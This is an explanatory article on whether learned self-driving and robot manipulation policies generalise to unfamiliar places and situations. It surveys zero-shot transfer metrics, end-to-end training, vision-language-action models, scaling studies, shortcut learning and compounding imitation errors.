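# Do Learned Driving and Robot Systems Generalise Beyond Their Training Environments?

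## What generalisation means for machines that drive and handle objects

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well in situations that the training data did not contain. Engineers once programmed most of the behaviour of robots and experimental driverless cars with hand-written rules. Now they mostly train these machines with deep learning, which fits large neural networks to recorded examples or to practice in simulation. No training set includes every street or kitchen that a machine will meet, so the machine must also work in places it was not trained on. Developers report that the learned skills carry over to unfamiliar places and situations. Critics say they often don't, and the two sides do not always mean the same thing by "generalisation".

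*Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tests in Singapore a driving system trained only on recordings from Boston. The experiment used about two hours of training recordings from each city. The trained system is a policy, a learned function that turns what a system observes (here, camera images) into what it does next (here, a path for the coming three seconds). The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training data came, with their frequencies. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system meets in use. Here, traffic keeps right in Boston but left in Singapore, where junctions and buildings also look different. An unfamiliar Boston street is still in-distribution for this policy because it resembles the training data. Singapore is out-of-distribution,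 though that label means little without a description of how the city differs from the training data.

The test was also zero-shot, meaning that the policy got no further training or tuning for the new city. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the name refers to the number of practice attempts allowed; transfer learning, a neighbouring field, allows some practice in the new setting first. The distinction matters when reading company announcements. A firm that gathers data in a new city for months before opening there has shown that its system can adapt, which is valuable, but it has not shown zero-shot generalisation. Zero-shot performance matters even for a system that will keep learning, because a car that will improve in Singapore still has to be reasonably safe on its first day there.

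### The generalisation gap

The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

gap(π) = R(π, familiar conditions) − R(π, new conditions)

Here π is the policy and R is its average score. A robot that succeeds in 90% of attempts in its training kitchen and 60% in an unfamiliar one has a gap of 30 percentage points. When the measure is an error instead of a score, the order of subtraction is reversed, so a larger gap still means a larger drop in performance.

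A policy can have a small generalisation gap because it performs badly everywhere. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, so they want the gap reported alongside the test score, never instead of it. The gap can also shrink because the new conditions happen to be easier.

Dividing instead of subtracting gives a different picture again. Naeinian and colleagues report ratios: the error in the new city over the error at home. Their error is the average distance, in metres, between the path the policy planned and the path the human driver actually took. Two of their Boston-trained systems, which differ in the image network at the front and in the pictures used to pretrain it, came out like this:

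| Image network | Error in Boston | Error in Singapore | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, pretrained on general photographs | 2.38 m | 3.50 m | 1.12 m | 1.47 |
| I-JEPA, pretrained on driving images | 0.70 m | 1.24 m | 0.54 m | 1.77 |

The DINOv2 system generalises better if we compare errors by ratio, but that is because its error was already large where it was trained. The I-JEPA system generalises better if we compare them by difference, and it also plans paths far closer to the human one in Singapore. Differences can mislead too when the numbers are small. If a crash rate rises from one to five per million miles, the difference looks negligible even though crashes have become five times as frequent. It is safer to find the two raw figures and do the arithmetic oneself.

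Researchers also use "generalisation gap" when there is no shift between training and test conditions. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) defines it as the expected error over the whole range of situations minus the average error on the recorded examples. This gap arises because the recordings are only a sample of those situations. Researchers using Procgen, a suite of video games with program-generated levels, train on 200 levels and test on the full range that the same program can produce. A good result there is real generalisation, but it is weak evidence that a driving system would cope in a city where traffic keeps to the other side of the road.

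### Four things the word can mean

Robotics has no agreed test of generalisation. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call its measurement "the Wild West of modern robotics", because each group picks its own changes and settings. Most claims in this dispute concern one of four abilities.

One kind of generalisation is tolerating changes in appearance. Gao and colleagues start from a simple task, "put carrot on plate", and alter one thing at a time. Recolouring the sink or the plate changes the images but not the correct movement, so the policy only has to ignore the difference. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Xie, Lee and colleagues varied factors such as lighting and camera position separately. They found that some were consistently harder than others,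 in much the same order in simulation and on a real robot.

Handling new places is harder because many things change at once. Some changes are cosmetic, but others alter the correct action. For example, a right turn crosses oncoming traffic in Singapore but not in Boston. A wet or gravelly road changes how the car responds to braking. For a robot arm, a new place might be a kitchen with a higher worktop and more clutter.

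Generalising to new tasks means handling a new goal, perhaps in familiar surroundings. For example, a robot that has learned to pick up a bottle may be told to rotate it, which requires a movement it has never practised. Sometimes only the wording of the instruction is new. "Put the orange object on the plate" calls for the same motion as "put carrot on plate", but the policy has to connect "orange object" with the carrot. This kind of generalisation matters more for robots and software agents than for cars, whose task stays roughly the same from trip to trip.

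The last ability is coping with events that no one anticipated. Driving has a long tail of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. This ability is harder to test than the others because testers can only introduce changes that someone has anticipated, such as the 22 kinds that Gao and colleagues list. The evidence therefore has to come largely from long use and from records of what went wrong.

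A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Gao and colleagues compared several robot policies under 55 altered conditions. Policies that coped well with one purely visual change tended to cope with other visual changes too, with an average correlation of 0.84. Between different categories of change, the average correlation was only 0.02. Even among changes of wording, doing well on one did not predict doing well on the others. These figures come from only a handful of policies, so the exact values deserve little weight, but they don't support treating a single success as proof of general competence. Much of the public dispute makes this mistake. A developer shows a robot tidying an unfamiliar house, and a critic replies with a driverless car stuck at a strange obstacle. Both may be right, since one is talking about new places and the other about the long tail.

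### How developers train these systems

Imitation learning trains a network, called a policy, to copy recorded human actions. Each training example pairs the sensor readings at one moment with what the human driver or robot operator did then. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average difference between its output and the human action. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), imitation learning remains the main method for learned driving, largely because recordings of human driving are plentiful. Its known weakness is that small errors can lead the policy into situations that the recordings hardly cover.

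Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of human examples. The system practises in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a reward, a number that rises when things go well. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over a whole attempt. Someone still has to write a reward that captures good driving and build a simulator close enough to reality. In driving, Guan and colleagues see reinforcement learning as most useful alongside imitation, for instance to teach a policy to recover from its own mistakes.

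The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models. It splits its input into small pieces called tokens, such as fragments of words or patches of an image, and computes how strongly each token should influence the others. Movements can also be represented as tokens, so the same design can be used for control. To build a vision-language-action model, developers take a network pretrained on images and text from the internet and train it further, usually by imitation learning on robot demonstrations, to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They hope that because the pretraining data already includes objects such as carrots and plates, the network will need fewer demonstrations to learn to handle them.

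A world model predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action. Training reduces its prediction error using recordings, which already contain the right answer because the next second of video shows what followed. Another part of the system has to use these predictions to choose an action, typically by proposing several paths, predicting the outcome of each and picking the one that scores best. Some systems use the world model only during training, to help the network form a more useful representation of the scene. Guan and colleagues warn that a world model's predictions can be unreliable in rare situations, where planning most depends on them.

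Any of these methods can be used in a modular or an end-to-end design. In a modular car, one component detects objects, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path and a fourth steers and brakes. Engineers build each component to meet its own target and connect them by hand. This makes faults fairly easy to locate, but information can be lost between components, and a detector can score well on a measure that hardly matters for planning. End-to-end training instead fits one network from sensor input to action, so that every part is adjusted to improve the final driving. The term is now used loosely. Guan and colleagues apply it to many systems that contain maps, lists of objects or even safety filters, so the label alone does not show how much structure the designers built in.

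### Where a car may drive, and how people test it

A company can sell rides before its system can drive everywhere. It can choose an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it permits the system to operate. The term comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that runs only within one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. This domain is easy to confuse with the training distribution, but the maker chooses it, and it can include situations that the training data do not. For example, unannounced roadworks fall within a city taxi's domain even if the training data contain nothing like them. The standard also notes that a maker may limit the domain for business reasons, so a small service area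 does not prove that a system generalises badly. Nor does a growing service area prove that it generalises well, if the company trained it for each new district.

The same standard sorts driving automation into six levels, according to who does what.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who takes over if it cannot continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | The human | No system to limit |
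| 1 | The human, with help in either steering or speed | The human | Limited domain |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road | The human | Limited domain |
| 3 | The system | The human, on request | Limited domain |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited domain |
| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, operates at Level 4. No Level 5 vehicle exists yet, according to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The levels do not rank systems by skill. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job. The maker assigns the level based on what it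 designed the system to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests could verify that level.

Level 4 also allows remote assistance, in which staff advise the vehicle from a distance when it requests help. A remote assistant might draw a new path around those unannounced roadworks for the car to drive by itself, in which case a person has done part of the generalising even though the car completes the trip.

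Researchers test driving policies in two main ways. In open-loop testing, they feed the policy a recording and compare its planned actions with what the human driver did. In closed-loop testing, the policy controls the car, in a simulator or on a road, and its actions change what happens next. Suppose a policy steers slightly too far left. In an open-loop test, the next image still comes from the human's well-centred car, so the error doesn't affect what the policy sees. In a closed-loop test, the car moves too far left, and the policy then corrects the error or makes it worse. Open-loop testing takes few resources and is repeatable, but it cannot measure accumulating errors, recovery or the reactions of other drivers, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes. It can also penalise a safe choice because the human made a different one. A good open-loop score therefore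 does not guarantee good driving, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) had already noted. The Boston and Singapore errors given above in metres are open-loop figures. They measure distance from a human's path, and the policy did not control a car in those tests.

Closed-loop tests have their own problems, because simulated images differ from real ones and simulated drivers can behave oddly. Several benchmarks are only partly closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car moves freely, but the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths regardless of what it does. Researchers also use the term "closed-loop" inconsistently. Naeinian and colleagues apply it to the benchmark NAVSIM, while Guan and colleagues class NAVSIM as non-reactive and separate it from full closed-loop simulation. Before comparing two scores, it helps to check which parts of each test respond to the policy.

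### The three positions

Many developers believe that end-to-end training on sufficiently broad data is enough to produce policies that work in places and situations not covered in training. Critics argue that these policies fail, sometimes dangerously, when conditions differ from their training data. Others think machines can generalise widely, but only if they use a world model to predict the consequences of their actions or have some knowledge of the world's structure built in.

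## The case that broad data and end-to-end training are enough

This position draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay on the history of AI by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition kept building their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, eventually did better. Many developers of self-driving cars and robots expect the same in their field. They apply the lesson rather loosely, since some of Sutton's best examples were programs that learned by playing against themselves, whereas most driving and robot policies start by copying people.

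Three groups have made this case most fully: Wayve, a London company led by Alex Kendall that sells driving software to carmakers; Tesla's AI team, led by Ashok Elluswamy; and Physical Intelligence, a robotics company co-founded by Sergey Levine.

### Why hand-written rules run out

Elluswamy's favourite example, shown in his talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), is a car on a two-way road with a large puddle ahead, a long clear view and no oncoming traffic. The car should steer around the puddle through the oncoming lane. To produce this behaviour with rules, a programmer has to assign one penalty to driving through water and another to entering the oncoming lane, then adjust both for visibility, speed and traffic. Other situations need different penalties. In the same talk, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to finish crossing, but reverses and drives around some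 geese that are sitting still. A rule that covers both cases seems very hard to write. A network trained on recordings of driving can learn such trade-offs from what the drivers did.

Elluswamy also objects to the hand-made boundaries between modules. In end-to-end training, "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as Teslarati quotes him. A gradient shows which way to change each adjustable number in the network. If the planned braking comes too late, training can correct the layers that process the image as well as those that choose the brake pressure. Before adopting end-to-end training, Tesla used separate modules and rules, and Musk was at first unconvinced by Wayve's approach, according to Fortune (2025).

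In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall argued that hybrids of rules and learning often "get the worst of both worlds". But he also said that a developer cannot just add data and hope the errors go away, and that the architecture has to be safe by design.

I think the argument against rules is a strong one for expecting any list of rules to be incomplete, but it doesn't show that a network's training avoids the same problem.

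### How varied data could produce general skills

The positive half of the case starts from the problem that a driving policy receives so much input that it can learn many accidental correlations. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy estimated that thirty seconds of video from a car's cameras, with its other inputs, comes to about two billion tokens, which the network has to turn into roughly two, the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy's example of an accidental correlation is a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

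Suppose all the recordings come from one windy town where the busiest junctions have trees. Shaking branches then predict braking fairly well, so training is unlikely to remove the connection. Recordings from treeless towns and calm days would contradict it. To keep its error low across all of them, the network has to rely on something that predicts braking everywhere, such as the red light or the pedestrian. Another million recordings from the windy town would not help. On this argument, variety matters more than volume, because training removes only the false connections that some recording contradicts.

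The argument then relies on interpolation, which means estimating a value between known ones. A policy trained on wet roads at 20 and 60 miles an hour has a reasonable basis for driving on them at 40. Driving at 100 would require extrapolation, or estimating beyond the known range, which is much less reliable. If developers keep widening the range of training conditions, more of the world falls inside it. This claim has to be about the network's internal description of a scene, in which an unfamiliar street might be a new combination of familiar widths, speeds and road users. It can't apply to raw images, because a new image almost never lies between old ones pixel by pixel.

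The argument is attractive because a network that learns what each feature contributes doesn't need to see most combinations of features. Ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, but ten well-chosen examples could show every value of every feature. Kendall described something like this when Wayve moved into Germany. He said the policy needed less new data because it had already learned to drive on the right in the United States, though it had to unlearn turning right at red lights. Physical Intelligence makes a similar claim for robot arms. It announced that its *π0.7* (2026) shows "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the policy recombines skills from different tasks. The policy used unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and it folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data.

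However, features do not always contribute separately. A red light means stop and an officer waving traffic through means go, but the right action for a driver who meets both is not halfway between the two. Kendall defines a corner case as "a couple of edge cases coming together in a corner", and knowing the parts helps least with these combinations.

Kendall does not expect to collect every case either. With unlimited training data, he said, the policy would be "just a lookup data table", but this is not economically or technically feasible. He is sure that Wayve's approach would reach Level 5 if scaled up without limit. Because data and money are limited, the practical question is whether a policy can learn enough from each recording to recombine what it has seen.

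Some developers say that their systems already work in a country or on a vehicle they were not trained on. Elluswamy said that Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first shipped its driving software there. Waabi (2026), a self-driving truck company, reported that its system drove a new Volvo truck with different sensors without retraining. Elluswamy supported his claim with selected videos, and Waabi published no mileage or failure rate, so it is hard to tell how general either result is.

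### How vision-language-action models use knowledge from the web

Robots have far less training data than cars, because someone usually has to operate the robot's arm to collect it. Vision-language-action models are trained partly on web data to make up for this. *PhysBrain* (2025) traces the design from Google's RT-1 and RT-2 through the open model OpenVLA to Physical Intelligence's π0 and Nvidia's GR00T.

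The system is built starting from a pretrained network, called the backbone. This network can already connect the word "carrot" with pictures of carrots, but it cannot produce movement.

One solution is to treat movements as words. RT-2 divides the range of each movement variable, such as the sideways shift of the gripper, into 256 intervals and gives each interval a token. The network then predicts action tokens as it would predict the next word. This keeps the original training method, but the intervals limit precision and producing tokens one after another takes time.

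Physical Intelligence's π0 instead used a flow-matching action head, a smaller network that produces a whole stretch of continuous movement at once. In training, the developers take a demonstrated movement a and some random noise ε, and mix them in proportion t, a number between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − t)ε + ta

The action head receives this mixture, the value of t and the backbone's description of the scene. It learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. In use, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in a few small steps to reach a usable movement. This helps when a task can be done well in several ways. If half of the demonstrators reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network trained to output the average would hit the cup. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to either complete movement. In π0.7, the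 backbone has four billion adjustable numbers and the action head 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, though Physical Intelligence gives more credit to its training recipe than to this architecture.

Training only on robot data from this point can damage what the backbone learned from the web. Developers therefore often mix robot data with web data, so the network answers questions about images in some examples and predicts movements in others. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes such joint training on about 38,100 hours of movement data. Only 1,933 of those hours are original video of human hands. The team rendered the same actions as if 15 different robots had performed them, producing another 24,808 hours that give the policy more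 variety in robot bodies but no new human actions.

The Qwen team supports scaling but argues that adding mixed robot data produces "interference rather than synergy" until someone converts it to a common format, because different robots record the same physical motion as different numbers. It also calls most of the generalisation reported for these models "largely superficial", because the tests change little more than appearance.

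*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a test of how much pretraining contributes to one task, pouring from a bottle into a mug. A policy whose image network was pretrained on photographs and then fully fine-tuned on the demonstrations scored 0.90 out of 1 in new surroundings. The same network scored 0.03 without pretraining, and 0.00 with pretraining but no fine-tuning. On this task, the policy needed both general visual knowledge and robot training to adapt it. The image network had no language training, so the test does not measure what text contributes.

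### What the scaling studies found

Lin and colleagues mainly asked how performance in new settings depends on the amount and variety of data. They recorded people using a hand-held gripper to do the pouring task and to pick up a computer mouse and place it on its pad. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments and tested each in eight environments not used in training. Testers scored each stage of the task without knowing which policy was running. In further series, the researchers varied the objects, or the environments and objects together.

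The results roughly followed a power law:

Y = βX^α

X is the number of training environments, objects or environment–object pairs. Y is the shortfall from a perfect score, so a policy that scores 0.9 has a Y of 0.1. The constant β sets the starting level, and the exponent α, which is negative, sets how quickly the shortfall shrinks. Fitting the equation to the paper's raw scores by least squares gives these values:

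| What the researchers increased | α, pouring | α, mouse | Shortfall left after doubling, pouring | Shortfall left after doubling, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | −0.84 | −0.47 | 56% | 72% |
| Objects | −0.70 | −0.70 | 62% | 62% |
| Both together | −0.58 | −0.68 | 67% | 62% |

On the fitted curve for the pouring task, a policy trained in 16 environments scores about 0.89, or 0.11 short of perfect. Doubling to 32 environments multiplies that shortfall by 2 to the power −0.84, or 0.56, which leaves about 0.06 and raises the score to 0.94. The next doubling would add only about 0.03, since each one removes the same fraction of a smaller shortfall. Cutting the shortfall tenfold would require about 15 times as many environments for pouring, but well over a hundred times as many for the mouse task.

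Recording more demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With 16 environments and 64 objects, performance levelled off at around 800 of the more than 6,400 demonstrations available. This is good evidence for the proponents' view that variety matters more than volume. Lin and colleagues then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts, respectively, in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects.

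These are impressive results for so little data, but each policy performed only one tabletop task. The averages also hide some variation. The pouring policy succeeded every time in four of the eight test environments, but in only two of five attempts in another. Each fitted line is based on only six data points. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environment–object pairs, 37 times the largest number they used, but they did not test this.

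For driving, the most detailed study comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human drivers. The networks predicted how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. For a computing budget C, the best size of network N and number of training examples D grew as follows:

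N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

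Prediction error and failures in closed-loop simulation both fell steadily as the compute budget grew. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The closed-loop result matters because open-loop results, such as prediction error, may not carry over to real driving, as Elluswamy acknowledged in his 2025 talk. Baniodeh and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together, at least when they compared networks of the same design and changed only the scale.

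The study supports end-to-end driving less directly than it may seem to. Its networks received positions of road users, road lines and traffic lights from a separate perception system, not raw camera images. It also did not test them in cities missing from the training data. And a power law with a constant added fitted the prediction error better than a power law alone:

L = aC^b + L∞

Here L is the error, a and b are fitted numbers, with b negative, and L∞ is the error that would remain however much computing power was added. Some of this remaining error may come from the unpredictability of other people. Some may also come from limits in the data and the perception system, which developers could reduce. The study could not separate these two sources.

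### Whether the curves say anything about rare events

Both sets of curves show average performance, which can improve while a rare weakness remains. If a policy always fails in a situation found in one in ten thousand test scenes, fixing that failure would raise its success rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Small tests are even less informative about rare failures. Lin and colleagues ran 40 trials per policy, and a problem that occurs once in a thousand attempts has a 96% chance of not appearing in that many trials.

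The amount of data needed depends on how long the tail of rare situations is. If the second most common kind of driving situation is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on, then the share of driving made up of kinds not yet recorded falls with the square root of the amount of data. Making that share ten times smaller takes a hundred times the data. The real tail may be shorter or longer than this. Neither scaling study measured it, so a smooth curve for ordinary kitchens or ordinary traffic doesn't show how much data is needed to cover rare situations.

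Proponents reasonably reply that they do not sample at random. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear only five or six times in the 5.6 million miles of Waymo's study, but about ten thousand times in ten billion miles of driving by Tesla's customers. Elluswamy says that Tesla uses automatic triggers to find such events, for example by comparing the network's predictions with what then happened, and adds them to its training and test sets. An earlier study by Zheng and colleagues offers some outside support. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, it used 30,000 hours of driving and found large gains from increasing the share of long-tail scenarios. Developers can also create rare events. Tesla uses a learned simulator to alter an ordinary motorway recording so that another car cuts across the Tesla's path, though the result is only as good as the simulator.

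Proponents also argue that a rare event need not be entirely new to the policy. Elluswamy showed a Tesla braking when the car ahead began to spin, before that car had hit the barrier and bounced back into the lane. Kendall reports that Wayve's cars slow down in fog and edge forward at blind turns. If this kind of caution carries over to unfamiliar situations, a policy may not need to recognise exactly what is happening to stay safe. This is probably the proponents' best answer, but the companies chose these examples, which don't show how often the same policies failed to react.

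In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has "a super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Tesla's customers passed that total within months. The motoring site Carscoops noted at the time that Tesla still had no unsupervised version for them, although by June the company was running some taxis with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas. The electric-car news site Electrek doubts that any mileage figure could show when a car is ready. Lin and colleagues' results give a reason to agree, since their robots benefited from the number of different places and objects, which mileage does not measure.

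## The case that learned policies break outside their training data

Critics of learned driving accept that more data makes a policy better on average, but they doubt that it makes the policy reliable in situations unlike its training data. They expect such situations to keep arising. Four of these critics have argued this publicly for years, though they disagree about what it implies.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that an edge case is anything the training data under-represent, whether or not people find it strange. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. An edge case can also be a new combination of ordinary things, such as a person, a pole and a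 stop sign. A car should stop for a pedestrian resting a hand on a stop sign's fixed post, then go once the pedestrian has let go and crossed. But if a construction worker is holding up the sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, attributes failures outside the training data to the way neural networks learn. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he calls outliers their "Achilles' Heel", because training shapes a network's behaviour mainly near the training examples, and handling an outlier often means going beyond them.

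In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road safety regulator, argues that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement when information is missing. Her example is a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' taxi company, that braked to a halt halfway through a left turn. Its software had wrongly predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn, and that car hit it. Cummings also warns that a trained system goes out of date as vehicles and roads change. When another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, the company blamed software that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the correct laser readings.

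Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built humanoid robots at MIT and later sold them to factories, is more hopeful about cars than about robots. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he writes that Waymo has a chance of succeeding. But he expects the dexterity of robots in real use to stay "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", because he thinks humanoid-robot companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing.

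The critics differ most over remote assistance. Koopman calls it the "unlikely hero" of edge cases, provided companies treat it as safety-critical work. Cummings takes the opposite view. The Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, which summarises an interview with her, lists "how laughable remote operations are" among the topics. Brooks thinks a car that needs remote help is not the driverless car that companies promised. Marcus wants researchers to look for new methods, as he wrote in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*. None of these views is a call for a ban, and Cummings says even asking for a pause would be irresponsible.

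By Koopman's definition, any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is an edge case, so the claim that edge cases cause such mistakes cannot be proved false. A testable version of the claim has to explain how unfamiliar conditions lead to wrong actions. Machine learning research offers three explanations, and some have held up better than others since 2025.

### Cues that predict the right action without causing it

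Training rewards a network for using any cue that predicts the answer, and the easiest cue is not always the relevant one. Relying on an easy but irrelevant cue is called shortcut learning, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) examines across several fields of deep learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that an image classifier may rely on the background or texture instead of the object. Such a classifier may label the same object differently in different surroundings.

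A policy trained to copy a person's actions can learn a shortcut called causal confusion, in which it treats something that merely accompanies an action as the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies that have identical networks and learn from the same recordings, but the dashboard is visible in only one policy's images. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy with the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy doesn't brake. The policy without the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

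Past actions can mislead a policy in the same way. In a minute of driving recorded at ten frames a second, a driver might brake once for three seconds. A policy that just repeats the previous action would be wrong on two of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends. It would be 99.7% accurate, but if it controlled a car it would never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

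Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Two policies learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and one of them also received the car's past positions. That policy predicted unseen recordings better, with an error of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely. The extra information made the driving worse, and anyone choosing a policy by its open-loop error, meaning its prediction error on recordings, would have picked the worse driver.

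Varied data removes only some false correlations. Recordings from treeless towns contradict a link between shaking branches and braking. But the brake light follows the brake pedal in every town, so recordings from more places contradict the shortcut of braking when the light is on only at the instant each braking begins. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) analyses a more extreme case, in which part of a network can solve its training problem exactly by copying one of its inputs, a shortcut that no amount of data removes.

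Information beyond passive recordings can correct this error. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then let versions with different subsets act and kept the subset that earned the most reward. In another variant, they asked an expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagreed most. Either method would quickly expose the brake light as a misleading cue. However, the benchmark tasks were simple, and the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. A real camera image also does not come divided into a short list of possible causes.

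The best recent evidence on robots supports both sides. In *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) gave a robot policy a different goal without changing the scene. The policy kept moving towards the old goal, which suggests that it was relying on how the scene looked. They then changed the training, first teaching the action network without images, from the instruction, the robot's state and the gripper's target position. They let it use images only after that, and only through a narrow channel that had to reproduce the target position.

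With the same demonstrations, this raised success rates in altered simulated scenes by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points across all four network designs tested. The critics were therefore right about the fault but can't assume it is permanent. Even with this improvement, the best design succeeded 87% of the time in the altered scenes and the weakest 61%, compared with about 98% for both in familiar scenes. Some of the remaining gap may have other causes. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, from November 2026, still calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and says that no fix designed for one form of it has yet been shown to work on another.

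### How small errors compound

A policy trained to copy an expert can also fail because its own mistakes take it into situations the expert never encountered. Suppose the policy runs for T steps and, in situations the expert does encounter, chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step. After the first wrong action, it may be in a situation that the training data doesn't cover, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the expected number of wrong actions can then grow with the square of T.

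The derivation is short. Until its first mistake, the policy sees only what the expert would have seen, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. That mistake can spoil step t and every step after it, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

For large T this is about half of εT². The published bound is the full εT² because its ε is an average over the whole run, and the mistakes might all come at the start, when they do the most damage. If the policy recovers after each mistake, the expected loss is only the expected number of mistakes, εT.

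With ε = 0.000001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound εT² is 1 and εT is 0.001. The difference is a factor of a thousand, but compounding only increases the number of steps lost after a first mistake, not the chance of making one. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, at least 999 runs in 1,000 contain no mistake, with or without recovery. In the remaining run, a policy that recovers loses one step, and one that never recovers loses about 500 on average.

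Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The developers train a policy on the expert's recordings and let it act. They ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, add those answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce. The extra cost is then at most

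uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The new ε may also be larger than the old one, because the policy now has to perform well in odd positions as well as ordinary ones.

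DAgger needs an expert to label thousands of situations, and a car cannot safely collect them by making mistakes in real traffic. Developers therefore use more practical substitutes, such as recording people as they correct a car or robot that has started to go wrong, or letting the policy practise in closed-loop simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes this kind of simulated practice on a very large scale, with an automatic critic whose feedback guides reinforcement learning.

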